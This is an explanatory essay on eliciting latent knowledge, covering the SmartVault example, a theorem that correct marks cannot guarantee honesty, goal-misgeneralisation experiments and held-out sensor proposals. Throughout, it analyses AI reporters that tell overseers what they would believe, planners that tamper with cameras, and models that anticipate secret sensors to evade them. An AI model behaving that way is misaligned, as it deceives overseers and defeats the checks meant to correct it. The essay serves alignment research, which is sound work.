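# Intervention designs for eliciting honest reports from AI systems that know more than their overseers

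## The problem, and what it means to alter a variable in training

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things that its overseers, the people who design the training, cannot observe. An evaluator, which may be an overseer, another person or a program, grades the system's answers, and training pushes the system towards whatever gets better grades. An evaluator that makes mistakes will sometimes reward a false answer. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, correct answers alone do not show whether the system has learned to say what it knows or what the evaluator would believe.

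*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named the problem. One family of responses changes the training itself. Overseers can remove an object, add a sensor, show the evaluator less, or teach the model a fact they already know, and then check whose knowledge the model's answers follow.

### The SmartVault

The report's running example is a building that uses sensors and machinery to guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. The AI's core component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecast footage, and a search procedure picks the actions whose footage they rate highest.

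Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some that rate well would swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor correctly forecasts this false footage. Christiano and colleagues infer that it must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could not otherwise have predicted what the camera would show. Adding cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that.

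They instead add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Training the reporter requires correct answers, which people can supply only for simple episodes, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly in harder episodes.

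Two different reporters would do perfectly on the easy episodes. An honest reporter translates what the predictor represents into the terms of the question. An evaluation simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude and gives that as its answer. (The 2021 report called them the "direct translator" and the "human simulator", names that *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses.) Wherever people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and so have, in the report's phrase, "identical loss", loss being the error score that training drives down. Where people make mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss because it copies them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this worry into a theorem about training that depends only on behaviour.

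### A smaller vault, as a diagram

The SmartVault has too many moving parts for arithmetic. A stripped-down version needs four variables:

- Y is the diamond, either present or gone. It is gone in half of all episodes.
- T is an override on the camera, active in 10% of episodes, independently of Y.
- C is the camera picture. It shows Y correctly unless T is active, in which case it shows "present".
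- W is a weight sensor under the diamond, and it always equals Y.

The AI sees C and W. The evaluator sees only C.

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of such a situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph of cause and effect, without loops, with three kinds of node: ordinary variables of the environment, the agent's decisions, and the utilities that make up its reward. An arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility stands for causal influence, while an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses round nodes for ordinary variables, squares for decisions and diamonds for utilities, with dotted arrows into decisions.

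In the small vault, arrows run from Y and T to C, and from Y to W. Dotted arrows run from C and W to D, the AI's answer. Another arrow runs from C to E, the evaluator's best guess about the diamond. Arrows from D and E run to U, the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the guess and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from Y to U. The evaluator cannot see the diamond, so the reward can depend on it only through the camera.

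| Diamond (Y) | Override (T) | Share of episodes | Camera (C) | Weight (W) | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | off | 45% | present | present | present | present |
| present | active | 5% | present | present | present | present |
| gone | off | 45% | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| gone | active | 5% | present | gone | **gone** | **present** |

For an evaluator who knows the odds, the best guess is always what the camera shows. If it shows an empty pedestal, the diamond is gone, because the override only ever produces "present". If it shows the diamond, the diamond is there with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. The simulator therefore reports what the camera shows, while the honest reporter reports the weight sensor's reading. They disagree when the diamond is gone and the override is active, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of episodes.

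If the evaluator marks every kind of episode, the simulator scores 100% and the honest reporter 95%, so training favours the simulator. If the overseers keep the override switched off during training, both score 100% and the marks favour neither. The 5% of episodes where the two differ then occur only after training, when nobody is marking.

### Observable and latent

A variable is observable for a party if that party has direct access to it when it decides, and latent for that party otherwise. In the diagram, a party's observables are the nodes with an arrow into its node. The AI can observe C and W, while the evaluator can observe only C.

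Y is latent for both of them, meaning that neither sees it directly, but the AI always knows where the diamond is because it can infer this from W. T is harder to infer. When the diamond is gone, the AI can tell from the camera picture whether the override is active. When the diamond is present, both instruments show "present" whether or not the override is active, so the AI is left with the original 10%.

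"Latent" without qualification means latent for the overseers. Friedl and colleagues point out that the 2021 report never specified whose latents it meant, though every difficulty it raised concerns facts hidden from people. An AI can also know more than its overseers without having a private sensor. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a drone streams data from its camera and its LiDAR, a laser range-finder, to a human operator. The operator and the AI receive the same data, but the operator can't interpret the laser points, while the AI may infer from them the shape and distance of nearby objects.

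### Altering a variable

An intervention is a deliberate change to how a variable gets its value. The simplest kind fixes the value, which Everitt and colleagues describe as replacing the variable's usual mechanism with a constant, cutting every arrow into it. Forcing a value is different from observing it. An evaluator who sees "gone" on an untouched camera can be sure the diamond is gone. If the overseers wire the camera to show "gone" in every episode, the picture carries no information about the diamond, which is still there half the time, and the weight sensor still tracks it.

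A softer intervention replaces the mechanism that determines a variable but still lets the variable vary. Friedl and colleagues count any shift in a distribution as an intervention. In their example, a weather-reporting AI receives temperature readings that average 10°C in training, then readings from a hotter country that average 20°C.

In the small vault, as long as the evaluator trusts the camera, the two reporters disagree with probability g × t, where g is the probability that the diamond is gone and t is the probability that the override is active. If the override is switched off, they never disagree. Activating the override in half of all episodes raises the disagreement rate from 5% to 25%, and removing the diamond while keeping the override on makes them disagree every time.

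Overseers may be able to see a variable without being able to alter it, or the reverse. The formal statement of a training problem in Friedl and colleagues therefore lists the variables the developers observe separately from the interventions available to them. Johann Galle could see Neptune through his telescope in 1846 but could not move it, while a technician with a switch for the override may have no view of the pedestal. Altering a variable can also tell overseers its value. If they took the diamond out themselves, they know without a sensor that it is gone.

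That formal statement doesn't specify whether the evaluator is told about the intervention, yet this can determine whether the intervention separates the reporters at all. Suppose the overseers have removed the diamond and switched the override on. An evaluator who doesn't know this sees a diamond on camera and believes it is there. The honest reporter answers "gone" and the simulator answers "present". If the overseers tell the evaluator what they did, the evaluator believes the diamond is gone, and a simulator that keeps track of what its evaluator knows will also answer "gone". The intervention then no longer separates the reporters, even though the vault is in the same state.

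Less obviously, telling the evaluator only about changed odds can reduce how often the reporters disagree. If the overseers remove the diamond in 90% of episodes and run the override in 50%, an evaluator who still assumes the old odds keeps trusting the camera, and the reporters disagree in 45% of episodes. An evaluator who knows the new odds works out that a picture of the diamond is now right only about 18% of the time (0.10 out of 0.55) and guesses "gone" whatever the camera shows. The simulator does the same, so it differs from the honest reporter only when the diamond is present, in 10% of episodes. Friedl and colleagues assume in their main analysis that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Deliberately withholding the new odds from the evaluator violates this assumption.

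Creating a disagreement is also not enough, because someone has to grade the answers. An uninformed evaluator will mark the honest reporter down. If the overseers grade from their own record of where the diamond is, honest answers score better in those episodes, but the overseers have then become the evaluator, and a model can learn to report what the overseers would believe.

### Honest answers and true answers

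An honest report states what the AI considers most probable. Pr_A denotes the AI's own probabilities. In the small vault, an answer y is honest if Pr_A(Y = y | C, W) is at least as large as the probability the AI gives to the other answer. The answer is truthful if Y = y, whatever the AI believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) adds a third term, "undeluded", for a system that believes only true things. Honesty guarantees that a system states only truths if the system is also undeluded, but not otherwise.

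Friedl and colleagues illustrate the gap with a football referee who must rely on his linesmen to call offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time, and he trusts them. Once, they wrongly report a player offside, and he repeats the call. His call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who never err, but he has convinced himself that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report a player onside, he overrules them. He is also honest and wrong, but he had all the information he needed and failed to use it because his model of the world was mistaken.

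The definition covers only an AI's best guess. An AI that thought the diamond was 55% likely to be there would count as honest if it answered "present", even though that answer doesn't disclose its uncertainty. Friedl and colleagues accept this partly because language models mostly make plain assertions and rarely state probabilities.

Rewarding true answers is a reasonable way to get honesty when someone can check them. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after a match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. His best policy is to say what he thinks most likely. Overseers have no such check for latent variables. ELK also requires more than a good reward scheme, because the AI must keep answering honestly in deployment, when its answers are no longer rewarded.

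In the vault, the counterpart to the suspicious referee would be an AI that wrongly believes the weight sensor is broken. It relies on the camera instead, so when the override hides a theft, it honestly answers "present". Its answers match the evaluation simulator's in every row of the table, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell whether this AI is ignorant or is withholding what it knows.

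### Whether a model believes anything

All of this assumes that an AI system has beliefs to report, which some philosophers dispute. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into inflationists, who think it is appropriate to describe language models in at least some mental terms, and deflationists, who think it never is. One deflationist argument is that models fail on slight variations of problems they seemed to understand, so they never understood them. Another explains the models' behaviour causally, without referring to minds. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither argument decisive. People also make systematic errors, and nobody concludes that people cannot reason. They defend ascribing beliefs and knowledge to models, which on their view require little of a system, but urge much more caution about consciousness.

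Most of this discussion does not need a working definition of belief. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge, but they list the signs they would look for. The central one is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact in question, and that the model does better at its task because of it. In that sense, the vault's AI knows the diamond is gone if something inside it tracks Y and this improves its predictions. It need not have experiences, or a mind in any richer sense.

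Other researchers look for belief in behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a belief as a fact that the model has consistently internalised and that guides its answers. The test elicits the belief with a neutral prompt and compares it with what the model says under pressure to deceive. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) examined the assumption behind such tests. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked each model for 16 judgements or decisions per case. They then checked whether a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back. It predicted them well for highly capable models, with ranking scores of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Weaker models were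 much less predictable. In the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power.

That is fairly good evidence that belief is a useful notion for current models, though a sceptic can accept the predictions and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The result is also limited for ELK because it measures whether a model's answers and choices are consistent, and an evaluation simulator that always spoke and acted on its evaluator's beliefs would be consistent too. Telling whether the beliefs are the model's or the evaluator's requires some independent access to what the model knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" in cases where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

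## Marking answers only: what the 2026 impossibility theorem shows

The simplest way to train an honest reporter is to ask it questions, mark the answers and reward the right ones. Friedl and colleagues proved that this cannot guarantee honesty, even if every mark in training is correct. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to go wrong, and it rests on assumptions that overseers can sometimes break.

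### The training problem

Friedl and colleagues define a training problem as a causal influence diagram of the environment, together with the set O of variables that the developers can observe and the set S of interventions that they can carry out during training. O always includes the AI's answer D, since the developers hear it. In the small vault, O also includes the camera picture C, but not the weight sensor W or the diamond Y. S includes interventions such as removing the diamond or switching on the camera override T.

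To train an AI in this setting, the developers choose a reward function, which may depend only on variables in O. They also choose how to sample episodes, meaning which interventions from S to run and which ways of answering to try. They record their observations and the AI's rewards. An algorithm then turns a starting agent and these records into a trained agent.

In this formalism, an agent maps each intervention to a rule for answering, as if someone told the AI how the world had changed before asking it anything. In one example, a weather reporter's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" every day, and the AI learns of this. If the AI's reward depends on the actual weather, a capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. An agent is robustly capable on a set of interventions if it answers by an optimal rule under each of them. To solve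 ELK, training must produce an agent that is robustly capable and honest, including about the variables outside O.

### When correct marks reward honesty

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which true answers and honest ones coincide.

One condition is that every combination of readings the AI can receive determines the value of Y. The small vault meets this condition because the weight sensor's reading always equals Y. With the camera alone, the vault would fail it, since the camera could show the diamond even when the pedestal is empty.

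The other condition concerns capability, which Friedl and colleagues measure by regret, the expected reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that if an agent's regret stays below some small δ under every intervention in a certain broad class, the probabilities in its model of the world are off by at most an amount proportional to δ. Friedl and colleagues use this result to bound the error in the AI's probability for Y given its readings. The true value of Y has an actual probability of 1, so the AI gives it at least 1 − Kδ, where K is a constant that depends on the diagram. Once Kδ falls below one half, the true value is the AI's best guess, so its honest answers are the true ones.

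So if an AI is capable enough and has the information, rewarding truth rewards honesty, though only in the episodes that somebody can mark.

### Two goals that earn the same marks

What happens in the unmarked episodes depends on the goal the AI has picked up. A training environment is ambiguous between two reward functions if, under every intervention in S, both have the same set of optimal policies. The two diverge substantially if, under some other intervention, every policy that is best for one does very badly by the other. (Friedl and colleagues leave "very" without a number.)

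Lemma 1 combines these definitions by considering an agent that is optimal for the rival reward Ũ under every intervention, both inside and outside S. Because the environment is ambiguous, whatever is optimal for Ũ within S is also optimal there for the training reward U, so this agent earns full marks throughout training. A training strategy that may return any agent with full marks may therefore return this one. Under the intervention where the two rewards diverge, the agent pursues Ũ competently and scores very badly on U. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of skill.

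Lemma 1 applies to any training that uses rewards. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 apply it, or the reasoning behind it, to an evaluator E whose verdict decides the mark.

### An evaluator that errs during training

Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI sees, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. In the small vault, this happens whenever the override hides an empty pedestal.

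The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so the optimal answer in that case is "present". An agent that answers "gone" is not optimal, and therefore not robustly capable. If S contains even one intervention with learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent answers dishonestly under that intervention and is, by the theorem, an evaluation simulator.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. Suppose the override stays off and the evaluator misreads the picture in a random 10% of episodes. The AI can't tell which episodes these are, so its best guess about the verdict is still the diamond's true position. Honesty scores 90%, and no other policy scores more. An AI without the weight sensor couldn't learn the override mistakes either, because it would make the same ones.

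### An evaluator that never errs during training

Now suppose that overseers have removed every mistake from training, for example by asking only easy questions. Theorem 5.2 covers this case. Its proof compares two reward functions, here given descriptive names:

- **U_truth** is 1 if D equals the value of Y that is most probable given the AI's readings, and 0 otherwise.
- **U_eval** is 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

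Under every intervention in S, the evaluator's most probable verdict is also the most probable truth. The same answers are therefore optimal for both functions, and the training environment is ambiguous between them. By assumption, the evaluator errs under some intervention outside S. Under that intervention, the answer that scores 1 on either function scores 0 on the other, so the two functions diverge. Lemma 1 therefore applies, and training may return the evaluation simulator, the agent that optimises U_eval.

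The vault's 5% disagreement rate can still count as doing "very badly" because the definition requires only one intervention under which the gap is large, such as removing the diamond and keeping the override on.

The evaluator rewards D = E, so a simulator that keeps matching E after training pursues exactly what it was rewarded for. Calling its goal the wrong one is slightly misleading, because it is the honest reporter's goal that departs from the reward as written. Overseers want a generalisation that they never specified, and could not have specified, because Y is not in O.

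Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict whether code is correct, with an engineer's verdicts as labels. Even if every label is right, training does not determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's verdicts. The predictions would differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 depends most heavily on indifference. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may return either. The conclusion then follows in a few lines, and a critic could fairly say that the theorem mostly restates its premise. But the proof also shows that perfect marks give developers no reason to abandon that premise. Both agents would leave the same records of answers and rewards, so the records can't distinguish them. Only the algorithm's own biases or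 information besides behaviour could favour one agent over the other.

The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers share one set of variables, so that "the diamond" refers to the same thing for both. In reality a model may divide up the world differently, which Christiano and colleagues treated as a separate difficulty. The theorem also covers only questions about the values of variables, not questions about what causes what. Both assumptions make the overseers' task easier, so dropping either one would not help them avoid the impossibility result.

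Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the AI's decision affects its reward only directly, not by changing something else in the environment that the reward depends on. A reporter that only answers questions meets this condition, but an AI that also operates the vault's machinery does not, because its actions move the diamond. The two theorems also require an environment in which the best policy changes with the circumstances, and even then they hold only for "almost all" environments. Theorem 5.2 doesn't need these assumptions or the "almost all" qualification.

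The theorem requires an evaluator that errs somewhere outside S. If the evaluator were right under every possible intervention, U_truth and U_eval would not differ, but then the variable would hardly be latent.

### Three designs for the small vault

The following figures illustrate the theorems and do not come from Friedl and colleagues. Each design has 1,000 marked training episodes, and the diamond is gone in 500 of them. After training, the override is active in its usual 10% of episodes, and nobody records when.

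In design (a), the overseers never use the override, and the honest reporter and the simulator both score 1,000.

In design (b), the overseers switch the override on in 20 episodes, and in 10 of those the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it. The evaluator marks from the camera, and even if it knows the odds, it should trust a picture of the diamond, which is right in 500 of 510 cases. The honest reporter therefore loses a mark each time it answers "gone" in those 10 episodes. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable, so Theorem 5.1 applies. Honest reporting would have tied without the staged override, but it scores lower here because the overseers staged the override without changing the marking.

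In design (c), the evaluator has the camera and the overseers' record of what they staged, including where the diamond was, so it marks all 1,000 episodes correctly. A simulator of the camera view wrongly answers "present" in the 10 crucial episodes. But another simulator reports what a judge with the camera and whatever record exists would conclude. It scores 1,000 in training, where the record covers every use of the override. Later there is no record, so it reports what a judge would conclude from the camera alone.

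| | Honest reporter | Simulator of the camera view | Simulator of a judge with whatever record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in (a), override never used | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marks in (b), 20 staged, camera only | 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Marks in (c), 20 staged, camera and record | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Expected errors in 1,000 later episodes | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Design (c) is clearly the best of the three because it penalises the simpler simulator without penalising honest reporting. It still can't distinguish the honest reporter from the simulator in the last column, which errs in 5% of later episodes.

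Unlike the others, however, that last simulator needs a clue beyond the readings as to whether a record exists. The readings are the same in a staged episode and a later theft (a diamond on camera and nothing on the scale), but it must answer "gone" in the first case and "present" in the second. An AI whose answers depended only on C and W would learn from design (c) to answer "gone" to that pair of readings, and would keep doing so in a later theft. Theorem 5.2 assumes the clue is available, since an agent in this formalism may use a different rule under each intervention. Whether a real model has such a clue depends on how closely the staged episodes resemble real ones.

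### The coin at the end of the level

Theorem 5.2 leaves open which of several tied goals a system will learn. The first experiments on this question used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

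A player that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a player that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

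Langosco and colleagues then added levels with a randomly placed coin to the training. When these levels made up just 2% of the training, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and failures became rarer still as the share rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team varied the coin's position within a limited range. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

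Those results are encouraging for design (c), which also stages the override in 2% of its episodes. They have no bearing on design (b), because the game always based the agent's reward on the coin's actual location. But 2% does not work as a general rule. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

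It is also hard to predict which substitute goal an agent will adopt. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, yet the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The CoinRun agent had two substitute goals at once. The part that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, but the part that chooses moves favoured going right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. An overseer who had inferred from the agent's own estimates that its goal was to reach the wall would have been wrong. Overseers who stage an episode to catch one kind of simulator can similarly miss another.

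### How rare a disagreement can be

The theorems of Friedl and colleagues concern exactly optimal agents, but actual training stops short of optimality. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analysed such training in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the substitute goal reduces reward, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let ε be the shortfall from optimal reward that training tolerates. They prove in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance still pursues the substitute goal after training.

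In design (c), the camera simulator loses marks in 10 of 1,000 episodes, so α is 1%. If training stops at 99% of the available marks, it can still produce this simulator, even though the evaluator caught it every time. In design (b), the honest reporter is the one that falls 1% short, so the same tolerance could occasionally help, but overseers would be relying on luck.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend letting an adversary choose the training levels. It searches for those where the current agent's regret is highest, so the agent learns to keep its worst-case regret small. Against a camera simulator, the adversary would hide an empty pedestal behind the override in every episode, raising the simulator's regret from 1% to 100%. Their second theorem shows that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of optimal under any mix of the available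 levels. In their experiments with maze-like games, these methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on a fixed mix of levels, though they didn't always prevent it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee requires a reliable reward in exactly the levels where the goals diverge. If the evaluator can see only the camera feed, an adversary that computes regret from the evaluator's verdicts will find the episodes in which honesty gets no reward, and training on those episodes will remove the honesty.

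### From easy questions to hard ones

Overseers of language models usually hope for easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a model trained on questions they can check carries the right habit over to questions they can't. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 69 pairs of training and test data, using reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better.

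They separated what a model can do from what training brings out of it. "Elicitation" is the model's accuracy on the test data after training on the other data, divided by its accuracy when researchers also train it on examples of the test task or a cleaned-up version of it. A model that scores 60% but could score 80% has an elicitation of 75%.

The models appeared to generalise well. The language model LLaMA-30B got 75% right on hard visual pattern puzzles after training on much easier ones, where guessing gives 50%, and it scored 84% on questions about American history after training on Python programming instructions. Clymer and colleagues then built test sets to find out what the models had learned to look for. Models often failed when the prompt offered "$100" for disobeying the instruction, apparently because a person might take the money. They also tended to prefer whichever response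 looked more like ordinary internet text, which partly explained the good scores elsewhere. On 6 of the 15 hardest pairs, even the methods that read the models' internal representations scored at or near chance.

The competitor to honesty here was a habit the models had picked up in pretraining that happened to fit the training examples, rather than either of the vault's simulators. The models are old and small by present standards, and the researchers scored judgements of other responses, so the results are weak evidence about a current system's answers. The method is more relevant today, because overseers learn little from good performance on harder questions unless the honest answer and its likeliest imitations differ on those questions.

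More recent tests support this. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, compared easy-to-hard methods with methods that use no labels. Methods without labels might seem to avoid the theorem, because there is no evaluator to simulate. One such method looks for answers that are consistent with one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) applied it to trivia with common misconceptions, solutions to school maths problems and the helpfulness of responses, using rules such as "two different answers can't both be true". According to Canavan and colleagues, training on the resulting labels could match training on correct ones when the training sets were small.

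Canavan and colleagues suspected that such test sets were too easy, because nothing in them stood out more than truth did. They took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2. The cue that lowered accuracy most, the stated opinion, is also the one most like an evaluator's belief.

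Their easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on statements that one number is larger than another. On a set of political claims, the probe's predictions of which were true matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, as did those of almost every other method compared. But the probe did well at distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one about 87% of the time, while no other method passed 75% when the training examples were all or nearly all safe. With the smaller 8B model, the probe's figure fell to 67%.

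No method was reliable across all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used base models from 2024 and left out ordinary fine-tuning on easy questions, which is the case closest to Theorem 5.2. They show that a method can pick out the wrong feature without warning, but not that fine-tuning would produce an evaluation simulator. Canavan and colleagues could measure the failures because they had the correct answers, which overseers asking about latent variables won't have.

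### Ways around the theorem

Indifference is the easiest assumption to attack. Developers who inspect a model's internals as well as its answers may be able to distinguish two agents that behave identically. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using such inspection to provide feedback.

The algorithm may also favour honesty without any help. In design (c), the honest rule is "report the scale", while the surviving simulator has to check for a record first and use the camera if there is none. If training favours simple rules, it should produce the honest one. That argument is much weaker for a language model, because most of its training consists of predicting what people write, so it may easily learn to imitate human beliefs. The preference for internet-like text that Clymer and colleagues found is some evidence for this.

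Overseers can also enlarge S by staging evaluator mistakes and then marking the answers correctly from their own record. Each kind of mistake they stage this way eliminates the simulators that would have repeated it. Theorem 5.2 still applies to the remaining kinds of mistake, so this narrows the gap without closing it. Staging works better if the model can't distinguish staged episodes from real ones, for the reason that design (c) showed. If overseers never reveal which episodes they staged and copy real conditions closely, it is harder for the model to learn to answer one way when they have a record and another way when they don't.

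A person might instead choose between the tied goals directly. Armstrong and colleagues let an algorithm explore CoinRun levels with a moved coin and no reward, and form two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training. A person then looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the one with the coin. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The figure deserves some caution because the algorithm is proprietary and its vendor ran the test. The method also relied on the person being able to recognise a coin. Overseers of the vault could make the equivalent choice if they understood that one hypothesis followed a scale and the other a camera, but not if they had to choose between two patterns of readings that meant nothing to them.

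Theorem 5.2 also assumes that the reward corresponds to an evaluator's verdict. It therefore does not cover training that offers no reward for persuading a judge, though the tests without labels suggest that such training may favor things other than truth.

Finally, overseers may settle for less than certainty. A strategy that produced an honest reporter 99 times in 100 would be compatible with the theorem. To measure that rate, overseers need cases in which they know what the model knows, and Friedl and colleagues propose building models with hidden knowledge to provide them.

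## Adding sensors and running experiments

Besides staging mistakes and marking them correctly, overseers can add instruments that make some latent variables observable. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers could ever observe every fact of interest, so the problem posed by Theorem 5.2 would remain.

Christiano and colleagues favoured adding sensors but did not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan may defeat every sensor and nobody can rule this out in advance. They also thought it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

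Other researchers looked for cleverer ways to use instruments. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates ideas from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and others, and describes how each could fail. The Center judges proposals by the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it finds a single consistent story in which the proposal fails, and it does not estimate how likely that failure is. None of the proposals or counterexamples below included an experiment.

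### Sensors the model does not predict

Overseers of the SmartVault could install a second, "held-out" set of instruments, such as cameras, microphones or seismographs, and never ask the model to predict their readings. They would show these readings to the people who grade the reporter's answers, without telling the model about them. This changes what the evaluators see without affecting the diamond.

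In the small vault, the held-out instrument could be a second camera. Suppose that in training the override affects only the first camera, in the usual 10% of episodes. After training, a more capable AI operates the override itself and covers both cameras in 2% of episodes, whether or not the diamond is there. The answers differ only when the diamond is gone:

| When the diamond is gone | First camera | Second camera | Honest reporter | Simulator of a judge with the first camera | Simulator of a judge with both |
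|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | gone | gone | gone | gone | gone |
| Override on the first camera only | present | gone | gone | **present** | gone |
| Override on both (after training) | present | present | gone | **present** | **present** |

The second camera does expose one simulator, the reporter that copies a judge who sees only the first camera. An evaluator who sees an empty pedestal on either camera knows that the diamond is gone, so this reporter loses marks in 5% of training episodes, while the honest reporter loses none.

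The Center's counterexample is a better simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and reports what a person would conclude from them. It also gets full marks in training, and afterwards it is wrong in 1% of episodes (0.5 × 0.02). The proposal fails because a model can predict a sensor's readings without being asked to. The model might notice the new sensors, or learn enough about the overseers' past actions to guess where they put them. If it isn't sure that a sensor exists, it can still predict what the sensor would show and what a person would conclude from seeing it. The Center thinks this might take little more computation than the original simulator.

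The marks given in training would reveal something about secret sensors even if overseers put the sensors on a closed circuit, collected all the model's data before installing them, and deleted any record of their own plans. If the first camera shows a diamond and the evaluator marks "present" as wrong, the evaluator must have another source of information, and training will favour a model that works out what that source shows. Readings that never affected the marks would be easier to hide, but they also would not train the reporter to be honest.

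### Cross-checking the predictions

John Wentworth avoids this dilemma in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* by not training a reporter. He thinks using held-out data to train an honest one would be "pretty hopeless". He aims only to find out whether the predictor predicts that a plan will tamper with the sensors.

In his design, the predictor forecasts every sensor, including the held-out ones. The planner, which chooses the actions, has a goal that depends only on the ordinary sensors. It picks the plan A that maximises

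E[u(O_after) | do(A), O_before],

where O_before and O_after are the ordinary readings before and after the plan, u scores the later readings, and "do" marks the plan as an intervention. The held-out readings H don't appear in this expression. Two plans that lead to the same ordinary readings get the same score, whether or not one of them also fakes H. If faking H uses up anything that would help with the ordinary readings, the planner will leave H alone. Overseers can therefore compare the predicted ordinary readings with the predicted held-out ones. If these don't match, the predictor probably expects tampering.

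This removes the planner's incentive to fool the held-out sensors, but it could still fool them by accident. One commenter on *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* pointed out that a screen some distance from two similar cameras would hide the diamond from both. Another added that the problem gets worse as the number of ordinary sensors grows. If overseers hold out only a few cameras from a large grid, the easiest way to fool the rest may also fool the held-out ones. Holding out a different kind of instrument, such as a scale, would be better because a screen doesn't affect it. But overseers need to know how the held-out readings should relate to the others when nothing is wrong. That is easy for two cameras side by side, whose pictures should match except for a slight shift, and harder for a camera and a microphone.

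An outside thief is a different problem because he may want to fool the overseers. Wentworth suggests comparing later readings with earlier ones. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the fake picture won't show it. This doesn't work if the thief put up the screen before the first recording, because the overseers then have no readings of the real diamond. It also doesn't work if the thief uses the real diamond to generate the fake readings. All the readings could then be the same whether or not a theft takes place, so the predictor could forecast them without the diamond's location and might never compute it. Wentworth has no solution for that case, though he expects one to exist. A thief who could run the overseers' own system would be even worse, because he could see what it predicted and do the opposite.

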